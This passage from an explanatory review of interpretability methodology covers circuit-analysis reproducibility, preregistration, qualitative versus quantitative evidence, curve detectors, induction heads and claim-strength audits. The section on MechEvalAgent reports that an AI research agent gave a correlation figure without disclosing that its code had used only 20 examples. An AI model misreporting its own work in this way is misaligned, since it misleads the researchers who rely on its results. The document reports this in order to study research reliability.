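This criterion would make hand-picked analyses easier to expose, but its result depends on who writes the list of analyses. A company could raise its modal share by leaving out analyses that reach a different answer. The criterion also gives each listed analysis the same weight, even if some methods are much better than others, and a claim supported by 95% of the analyses can still be false.

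### How circuit size affects the result

The median pair of circuits in Mahale's study shared only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Even if a circuit of 10 connections is entirely contained in one of 10,000, the two share only 0.1%. By Mahale's counts, one circuit was at least 25 times the size of the other in about 47% of pairs, so those pairs could not have shared more than 4%.

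When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell from 73% to 27%. It varied greatly with size:

| Connections in the circuit | Analyses | Flip rate | Flip rate for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The perfect agreement among the largest circuits means little, because random circuits of that size touch every component and so always produce the same statement. Without the two largest sizes, the flip rate for circuits of equal size is about 45%. So neither 73% nor 27% is a good single summary of how often two analysts would disagree.

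The circuits the methods found were more stable on average than random circuits of the same size, with a flip rate of 27% compared with 42%. The methods had therefore found some real information about the model. When size was not held fixed, the found circuits looked less stable than random ones, but Mahale says this is an artefact of the different sizes.

Another reason for caution is that 52% of the analyses were discarded because no circuit met the threshold. This happened in less than 1% of analyses that measured comprehensiveness (how much removing the circuit harms the model), but in 78% of those that measured sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone). As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for about half of the remaining analyses instead of the planned quarter.

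The study also has one author and covers one small model and one task. Mahale has planned a smaller repeat on Pythia 160M but has not run it, and says it is unclear whether the flip rate would be higher or lower in a larger model. The 73% figure is good evidence that analytic choices can change a conclusion about a circuit, but it is not an estimate of how often published circuits are wrong.

### Whether different circuits carry out the same mechanism

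Two analysts could also name different connections and still have found the same mechanism. Mahale, Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) changed the statistics of a task's inputs without changing the task and found circuits that differed in structure but carried out the same computation. They call this phantom specialisation. If these circuits were also interchangeable, a high flip rate would show only that the analyses had picked different but equivalent circuits.

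Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits succeeded on the same prompts, using measures from Bayat Makou's team. The two circuits in a pair had the same outcome, success or failure, on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, so they agreed hardly more often than expected from their overall success rates. Mahale concludes that the circuits were not interchangeable.

This answer is reasonable for circuits that do the task moderately well, but weaker at the extremes. Accuracy was as low as 51% at some circuit sizes, and guessing would score 50% if each prompt is a choice between two names. Circuits that hardly perform the task can't show whether it has one mechanism or several. At other sizes, accuracy was as high as 95%, and kappa can be low there simply because there are few errors to compare.

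The two results can also both be true, because Bayat Makou's team varied the inputs while Mahale varied the method of analysis. A fairer test would keep only circuits that perform about as well as the full model, then check whether the same interventions change their answers in the same way.

### What preregistration can and can't prevent

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and criteria before seeing the results. Lindsey and colleagues said they had not preregistered their attribution graph work. Mahale put a timestamped plan in a public repository before the main analyses, after a small trial that revealed the uneven discards. The plan required a flip rate clearly above 20% to support the main hypothesis. Mahale also wrote two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

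The plan limited how Mahale could turn circuits into statements. Other ways of grouping circuits by size would have given flip rates between 70% and 77%, and statements that ignored size would have given 57%. Without a plan, a researcher could have tried all of these and published the most striking result. Mahale also reported a failed hypothesis, that the circuits would be no different from random ones.

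But a preregistered test can still measure the wrong thing. Mahale also predicted that the statements would differ more than the circuits' behaviour, by at least 10 percentage points. The gap was 33 points, so the test succeeded. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six the behaviour differed more than the statements. The paper reports both results.

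### What running the code reveals

One ranking method in Mahale's study crashed every time, which is a common kind of problem. *The Story is Not the Science* describes MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that repeats interpretability research using its code, data and documentation. The paper applied the system to 30 research outputs. Human researchers had written ten of them, and AI agents had produced the other 20, half by repeating published work and half by investigating open questions.

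The study's reproducibility failure rate of over 90% reflects a strict standard. Each evaluation ran three times, and a check counted as failed if it failed in any run. A check with a 10% false alarm rate would have a 27% chance of giving at least one false alarm in three independent runs, and each output had to pass several checks. Some failures were also early coding errors that the original agent later fixed.

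In one case, rerunning the work changed a result. An AI agent had studied how a model predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the model's. MechEvalAgent reran the work and got 0.72, a closer match. The agent did not report that its code had used only the first 20 examples, while MechEvalAgent used the full dataset as instructed.

The agents also found problems in the files behind the human papers. One repository had no code for two of the paper's experiments, including its tests of robustness to attack. Another contained a notebook that would not open. Nobody could repeat those parts of the work from the files provided, though this doesn't show that the published results are wrong.

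Access to the code sometimes showed that suspicion of a researcher was unfounded. One human evaluator criticised an AI agent for switching to a different version of GPT-2 without explanation, but the agent's code would switch only if the first model failed to load.

To measure how much this access mattered, the study tested evaluators that could read the report but not the code, and others that could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with human experts averaged about 45%, compared with over 80% for the full system, and they tended to report too many failures. But only one person judged each output, and all three judges were co-authors of the study, so these figures don't show how well independent experts would agree with each other.

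The full system found 67 of the 87 problems the human judges had identified, and 51 they had missed. One of the 20 it overlooked was in a study of how a model handles instructions in several languages. The report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 across the whole task, but a human judge noticed that the number came from translation alone.

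## Which claims qualitative evidence can support

A summary number can hide what matters, as the +0.13 in the multilingual study did. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argue that this happens often in young fields, and that interpretability researchers should therefore treat direct inspection as serious evidence. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos had argued that the field relied too much on inspection and needed claims that a measurement could prove wrong.

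### Why a young field might look before it measures

Sciences often start with qualitative discoveries. People had to see cells through a microscope before cancer researchers could count white blood cells. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is still at an early stage. Researchers disagree even about whether it makes sense to describe a network in terms of features, so nobody can be sure that a given number measures something worth knowing.

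Even a correct number leaves out most of the data. The essay's example is Anscombe's quartet, four sets of 11 points with almost identical summary statistics. In each set, x averages 9, y averages 7.5 and the correlation is 0.82. On a graph, the first set is a loose line, the second is a smooth curve, and the third is a straight line with one point out of place. In the fourth, ten of the points have the same x value. An average interpretability score of 0.7 could come from features that are all fairly clear or from a mixture of perfect and meaningless ones.

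A single number is most useful for choosing between a few known hypotheses, but researchers in a young field may not know what the hypotheses are. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, and would not have discovered it by taking a measurement designed to choose between the listed sources. Olah and Jermyn argue that researchers need to look at rich data to find the right hypotheses.

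They also think numbers are popular partly because they are easy to defend. A line plot with error bars looks scientific in any field, even if nobody has shown that the plotted quantity tracks the property of interest. The automated scores that failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones are an example. They do not reject measurement, but say that metrics should grow out of inspection and that researchers should be sceptical of them at first.

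### A promising metric that inspection corrected

Their example from their own work concerns the penalty used to train SAEs. The standard penalty discourages strong activations as well as numerous ones, so features end up weaker than they should be. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to avoid this with a different penalty,

(A/B) tanh(Bx),

where x is a feature's activation and A and B are constants. The slope of this penalty is A / cosh²(Bx). Near zero the slope is A, so training still pushes weak activations towards zero. When Bx is 3, the slope is only about 1% of A, which leaves training with almost no reason to shrink a strong activation.

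The new SAEs did better on both of the usual measures, often by a wide margin. With the same number of active features, they preserved more of the language model's performance. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found the new ones much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that were active too often, some of them more than 10% of the time. Changing A, B and the SAE's design did not help, and the researchers put the method aside.

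This case is evidence that inspection can catch a problem the usual metrics miss. It also depended on measurement, because the activation frequencies explained what the researchers had seen. The note gives no ratings and does not report how many features the team inspected or whether they knew which SAE each one came from. Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. A blinded comparison would have let readers judge how much harder the features were to interpret.

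### Patterns too complex to be accidents

Olah and Jermyn admit that inspection can also mislead. To decide when to trust it, they look for a "signal of structure", a pattern that must come from the thing under study, even if nobody understands it yet, because it cannot be noise, an artefact of measurement or a reflection of something else.

The signal of structure has been compared to an informal version of statistical significance. A significance test checks whether the data fit a hypothesis chosen in advance better than they fit chance. With a signal of structure, the researcher did not predict the pattern, but it is so detailed that chance is not a serious explanation. Examples include Robert Hooke's drawing of cells and the pattern of weights between curve detectors, which are neurons in an image network that respond to curves.

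Olah and Jermyn say that such observations hold up even if they are hand-picked. Hooke's cells would still be real if he had also looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them. A complex enough pattern is unlikely to appear by accident, even in many attempts. If the chance is one in a billion for each attempt, it is still only about one in a million over a thousand attempts.

Three sentences that share a topic are much less complex than a drawing of cells. People often see patterns even in random sentences, as Bolukbasi's annotators did, so hand-picking matters a great deal for the figure about unit 2,417. There is also no agreed way to calculate the probability that a pattern in a picture arose by chance. Whether a pattern is far too complex to be noise is usually a matter of judgement, although that judgement is easy for Hooke's cells.

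This reasoning applies to patterns that arise by chance, not to artefacts, which can produce a detailed pattern every time, however few cases the researcher tries. Olah and Jermyn therefore make an exception for certain saliency maps, which look highly structured but mostly reflect the structure of the original image. They leave open whether such maps reveal anything about the network, but conclude that showing that they do would take some other argument or experiment.

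### Where the structure comes from

The exception applies to much more than saliency maps. Olah and Jermyn say that when several things interact, such as a network and an input, the researcher has to consider each as a possible source of the pattern. Most example explanations show a network responding to an input. In the figure about unit 2,417, people wrote the sentences about storms and snow, and the network only determined which ones ranked highest, so that ranking is the figure's only evidence about the network.

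A researcher can check the possible sources by changing one at a time:

| Possible source of the pattern | Evidence for that source |
|---|---|
| The input | The pattern is still there when a random network processes the same input |
| The tool | The pattern appears when the tool processes structureless data |
| The viewer | People who do not know the claim fail to see the pattern |
| Training | The pattern disappears when only the trained weights are replaced |

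The features for "papers" in random networks show why the first check is necessary.

The weights between curve detectors avoid this problem because they are part of the network and involve no photograph. They are random before training, so a detailed pattern in them is good evidence of learning. DeepDream, another of the essay's examples, is less simple because it alters an image to make parts of a network respond more strongly. If the starting image is a photograph, some of the structure in the result may have been there already, whereas noise contains no objects for the network to exaggerate.

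### The demand for claims that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos distrust visual intuition partly because networks have so many dimensions. In one or two dimensions, points drawn from a bell curve cluster around the centre. In 768 dimensions, the number BERT uses, nearly all of them lie in a thin shell between 25 and 30 away from the centre, at a typical distance of √768, or about 27.7.

This can make a picture of a neuron misleading. In an example they take from Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to images of random noise. A feature visualisation of that neuron might be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise the neuron responds to. They advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels, and to show where an example falls in the whole distribution.

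They also want researchers to say what result would count against a claim. They show how to improve a vague one in four steps, shortened here:

| Strength | Hypothesis | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | No result could contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, researchers should find selective neurons | Finding some does not show that the network needs them |
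| Average | If accuracy depends on selective neurons, switching them off should reduce it | An experiment could contradict it |
| Strong | Switching off curve-selective neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity, unless the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons | Two explanations make competing predictions |

Leavitt and Morcos had tested a related claim themselves. They trained image networks with a penalty that discouraged neurons from preferring particular classes. The networks largely did not need neurons with such preferences, and some performed better without them. Switching neurons off in an already trained network could not have shown this.

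### How the two positions bear on each other

Saliency maps are good evidence for Leavitt and Morcos's argument. People found the maps convincing, but Adebayo's experiment with random weights showed that some of them hardly depended on the network's weights. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found that showing people saliency maps did not improve their predictions of a network's answers, and a later study by Alqaraawi and colleagues found only a small benefit. Looking at more maps would probably not have revealed either problem.

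Later work on that experiment also supports Olah and Jermyn. Binder's team showed that colouring pixels at random would have scored very well on the randomisation test. The test was quantitative and falsifiable, but a good score did not mean that a method was faithful. Researchers had to think about what the score measured before they could trust it.

Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and Olah and Jermyn want measurement where researchers know what to measure. Their disagreement is about a narrower question, how much a striking observation establishes before anyone has measured it.

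Leavitt and Morcos say that proving something exists is typically a weak result, unless there was strong evidence against its existence. Some of the best qualitative discoveries fit this exception, and were important because people had good reason to doubt them.

The signal of structure also doesn't show that an interpretation is right. Olah and Jermyn write that people could argue over the interpretation of the weights between curve detectors, but that there is clearly something there. A label such as "bad weather" is an interpretation, so it could be wrong even if the pattern it describes certainly came from the network.

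### What a single example can prove

A single sound example can prove that something exists or refute a claim that something is always true. In one poem, a model prepared "rabbit" before writing the line. If the interventions were sound, this proves that the model can plan a rhyme, which refutes the claim that it never plans ahead. The example doesn't show how often the model plans ahead.

It is easy to mistake a larger claim for one about existence. "There is a unit that detects bad weather" sounds as though one example could prove it. Written out, it says:

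There is a unit u such that, for every input x, u is active exactly when x mentions bad weather.

The strict claim that unit 2,417 is active only on weather words covers every input, but the figure shows only that the unit was strongly active on three weather words. A single sentence in which the unit is active on "strike" would refute the strict claim.

Few researchers would defend the strict claim, since labels are approximations. A researcher might instead claim that the unit is active on at least 90% of sentences that mention bad weather. A single exception wouldn't refute this weaker claim. Testing it requires a random sample of such sentences, because a handful of successes doesn't come close to proving it.

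| Claim about the invented network | What one sound example can do | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Some unit is strongly active on a weather word | Prove it | Nothing |
| No unit is ever active on a weather word | Refute it | Nothing |
| The unit is active whenever the text mentions bad weather | Refute it, if the example is an exception | A test on many varied inputs |
| Most units have labels this clear | Very little | A random sample of units |
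| The unit is all the network uses to represent weather | Refute it, if another part also does the job | Tests of the unit and of the rest of the network |
| This method finds clearer units than an older one | Very little | Both methods tested on comparable random samples |

Claims of completeness are the hardest to support. A behaviour may have several equally good circuits, so Joshi and colleagues distinguish between showing that a circuit exists and showing that it is the only one. In many papers, the only sign of the stronger claim is the phrase "the circuit" instead of "a circuit". Joshi and colleagues also say that changing a circuit and seeing the output change shows that researchers can use the circuit to influence the behaviour, but not that the network would fail without it.

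### Curve detectors

Curve detectors are a good test of these arguments because researchers first noticed them by eye and then spent years measuring them. In mid-2018 Chris Olah noticed that a group of neurons in the image classifier Inception V1 responded to curves at different angles. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which Olah co-wrote, studied ten such neurons in one layer. The team expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

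They divided "these neurons detect curves" into four claims:

- **Causality:** the neurons respond to curves themselves, not to something that often appears with curves.
- **Generality:** they respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the colour, brightness or texture.
- **Purity:** they have no important second function.
- **Family:** together they cover every orientation.

Top-activating examples could not settle the first claim, because many of the images that most activated neuron 379 showed clocks. The researchers made feature visualisations of the neuron, and these always contained curves. They also drew artificial curves, varying one property at a time. Simple drawings activated the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image in the dataset. These drawings contained no clocks, so the result is strong evidence that the neurons respond to the curved shape.

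To find out what neuron 379 responded to at lower activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into four groups without seeing their activations. The groups were curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves facing the wrong way. He drew the same number of images from each band of activation, so the sample included weak and negative responses. The groups separated clearly by activation, and the images with strong activations were nearly always curves.

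The result was weaker across all the images that activate the neuron. The team weighted each activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 500 on one image in 1,000 counts as much as an activation of 5 on one in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake.

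They had some evidence for this, because tracing the causes of an activation revealed faint curves in many images labelled as unrelated. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages of curves, which made it hard to tell whether a faint curve was there. But using the neuron's response to correct the human labels makes the claim harder to refute. A second person who did not know the hypothesis could have relabelled the images.

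The researchers also left out a precision-recall curve. Most images labelled as curves fell in the range where the neuron was weakly active or inactive, and they thought labelling errors would distort recall too much for it to be useful. Their concern is reasonable, but the omission leaves the best-studied example in the field without a reliable figure for how many curves the neuron misses.

A year later, *Curve Circuits* (2021) tested the explanation by using it to build artificial neurons. The researchers worked out an algorithm from the network's weights, then set the weights of an artificial network by hand to carry it out. The artificial neurons responded much like the real ones to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations. The test is demanding because a vague or badly mistaken explanation probably wouldn't produce working neurons. It shows that the algorithm is sufficient for drawn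 curves, though the artificial and real neurons could still respond differently to natural photographs.

The claim about the family was less secure than the others. The original measurements showed gaps between the orientations that the ten neurons covered, and the team thought that neurons responding to two orientations helped to fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs on the same network and found additional curve features that filled gaps, so looking only at neurons had given an incomplete picture of the family.

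Cammarata and colleagues report that every vision model they explored in detail had curve detectors. They also found that in models trained on photographs of places rather than objects, the detectors had the same odd preference for small lines at right angles to the curve. This is evidence that curve detectors are common, but the detailed measurements, the hand-built copy and the later work with SAEs all concern Inception V1.

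### Induction heads

Induction heads are a similar case in language models. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that helps continue a sequence that has already appeared. If a text contains the name "Marta Kowalski" and later mentions "Marta" again, the head finds the token that followed the first "Marta" and makes "Kowalski" more likely to come next.

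Researchers at Anthropic found these heads by studying very small models with two layers of attention. In those models, a head in the first layer gives each token information about the one before it. The induction head in the second layer uses that information to find the token that came after the earlier "Marta".

A researcher can test this behaviour without relying on the structure of English by giving the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a guess during the first half has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being right. During the second half, a model with induction heads can do far better by copying. Grammar and topic cannot explain the result, because the repetition is the only regularity in the input.

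*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which it measured as how much a model's predictions improve later in a text. During training, induction heads appeared at the same time as this ability suddenly improved.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives six lines of evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning, and their strength depends on the model. The evidence is causal for small models made only of attention layers, but correlational for larger models. In the larger models, something else that developed at the same point in training could have caused the improvement in in-context learning, or induction heads could be only part of the cause. Switching the heads off is a more direct test of their role.

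The existence of induction heads is therefore much better supported than the claim about how much in-context learning they explain. Olsson and colleagues present the second claim as a hypothesis, but a reader who remembers only "induction heads explain in-context learning" will forget that.

### How strongly papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of this problem in February 2026. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and compared each claim's strength with that of the method behind it, rating both on the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder. For example, a probe can show only association, the bottom rung, but the codebook places the claim "the model encodes X" on the top rung, a gap of two.

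Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had wording that could imply more than the method established. The gap was one rung in 76 cases and two in 23. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. The rate averaged 64% in papers that looked for circuits and 35% in papers about practical applications.

Most of the judgements came from language models. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations with human oversight, and the researchers checked 43 claims against the papers. They then gave all 186 claims to seven models with the same instructions. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.66 for the strength of the method but only 0.56 for the strength of the wording.

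The models found gaps in 34% to 66% of the claims. Opus 4.5 itself found them in 42% when given a fixed prompt, almost 12 percentage points fewer than in the original annotation. These results suggest that about half of the claims have gaps, but this estimate is very uncertain.

The rules for wording also need more work. The codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but the paper's checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association, so an author could follow the checklist and still fail the test. When the researchers reclassified 12 claims whose gaps came only from conventional verbs or the word "the", the overall rate fell to 47%.

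The pilot measured how readers might interpret a sentence, not whether the underlying result was correct. The codebook's standard for "may encode" was as strict as its standard for "encodes". Several groups had independently replicated the findings of one of the papers that made overly strong claims. Joshi and colleagues say the rate is not evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy.

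Their checklist asks authors to state what they measured, which rung their method reaches, what alternatives remain and where the result applies. For unit 2,417, an honest caption might read:

> Among 160,000 sentences, this unit's three strongest activations were on words for weather that had disrupted a journey. We chose the unit from 1,000 units because it was easy to interpret. We did not test other causes of disruption or change the unit's activation.

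This is less exciting than "a bad-weather unit", but the figure supports all of it.

### Standards from other kinds of qualitative research

Social scientists have long experience of judging material that they can't reduce to a number. However, Johs, Agosto and Weber (2020), in *Qualitative Investigation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that social scientists and AI researchers use the word "qualitative" differently. In social science it means studying what things mean to people, often through interviews or observation, while in AI it often means any analysis that goes beyond numbers.

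AI researchers have often left out basic details about their methods, even in studies with people. Of the 22 publications that Johs and colleagues list, only eight named a way of analysing the answers, and three of those said only that the researchers had "coded" them. Coding means assigning pieces of data to categories, which can be done in more than 30 ways. Three of the six publications that used interviews did not say whether the questions were fixed or open.

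Coding would transfer well to example explanations. Researchers usually define the categories in a codebook, with rules for borderline cases. A codebook for unit 2,417 might be:

| Code | Use it when the marked word names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, journey disrupted | Weather that prevents or delays travel | Every ferry stayed in port because of the **storm** |
| Weather, no disruption | Weather with no effect on travel | We sat at the window and watched the **storm** |
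| Other cause, journey disrupted | Anything else that prevents or delays travel | No trains ran on Monday because of the **strike** |
| Neither | Anything else | She put the letter back in the **drawer** |

The unit should be active on the first two kinds of sentence if "bad weather" is right, and on the first and third if "things that stop travel" is right. To write the codebook, the researcher would have to consider sentences that the original figure left out.

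At least two analysts would then code a sample from the whole range of activations, without seeing the activations or each other's codes. They would report their agreement before resolving any differences. The curve detector study met part of this standard, because Cammarata used four defined categories and could not see the activations. It lacked a second analyst, who might have helped separate faint curves from afterimages.

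An audit trail is a record that lets someone else follow the researcher's decisions. For an example explanation, it would list every unit the researcher opened, the first label and any later changes to it, and the reason for choosing the published case. Readers could then count the attempts, which they need to do to judge a hand-picked figure. Software for browsing units could keep most of the record automatically, so researchers would be less likely to forget failed attempts.

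The record also has to describe the setting. Méndez Fernández and Wagner (2016), in *Case Studies in Industry*, draw on more than 30 studies of software companies. They suggest that researchers ask what information they would need to repeat a study and get similar results. For unit 2,417, that would include the exact model and layer, the collection of text, and the rule for choosing sentences.

Joshi and colleagues follow several of these practices in their pilot. They published the codebook, worked examples, a log of corrections and the annotations from all the models. They have held back the list of papers to give authors time to examine how their work had been annotated. Until they publish it, outsiders can check the calculations but can't easily check whether a sentence means something different in context.

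Interpretability researchers can also gather missing evidence more easily than most social scientists. A researcher who notices that the codebook has no examples of strikes can write fifty and run them through the network in a few seconds, whereas an interviewer may never be able to ask the same person the same question under different conditions.
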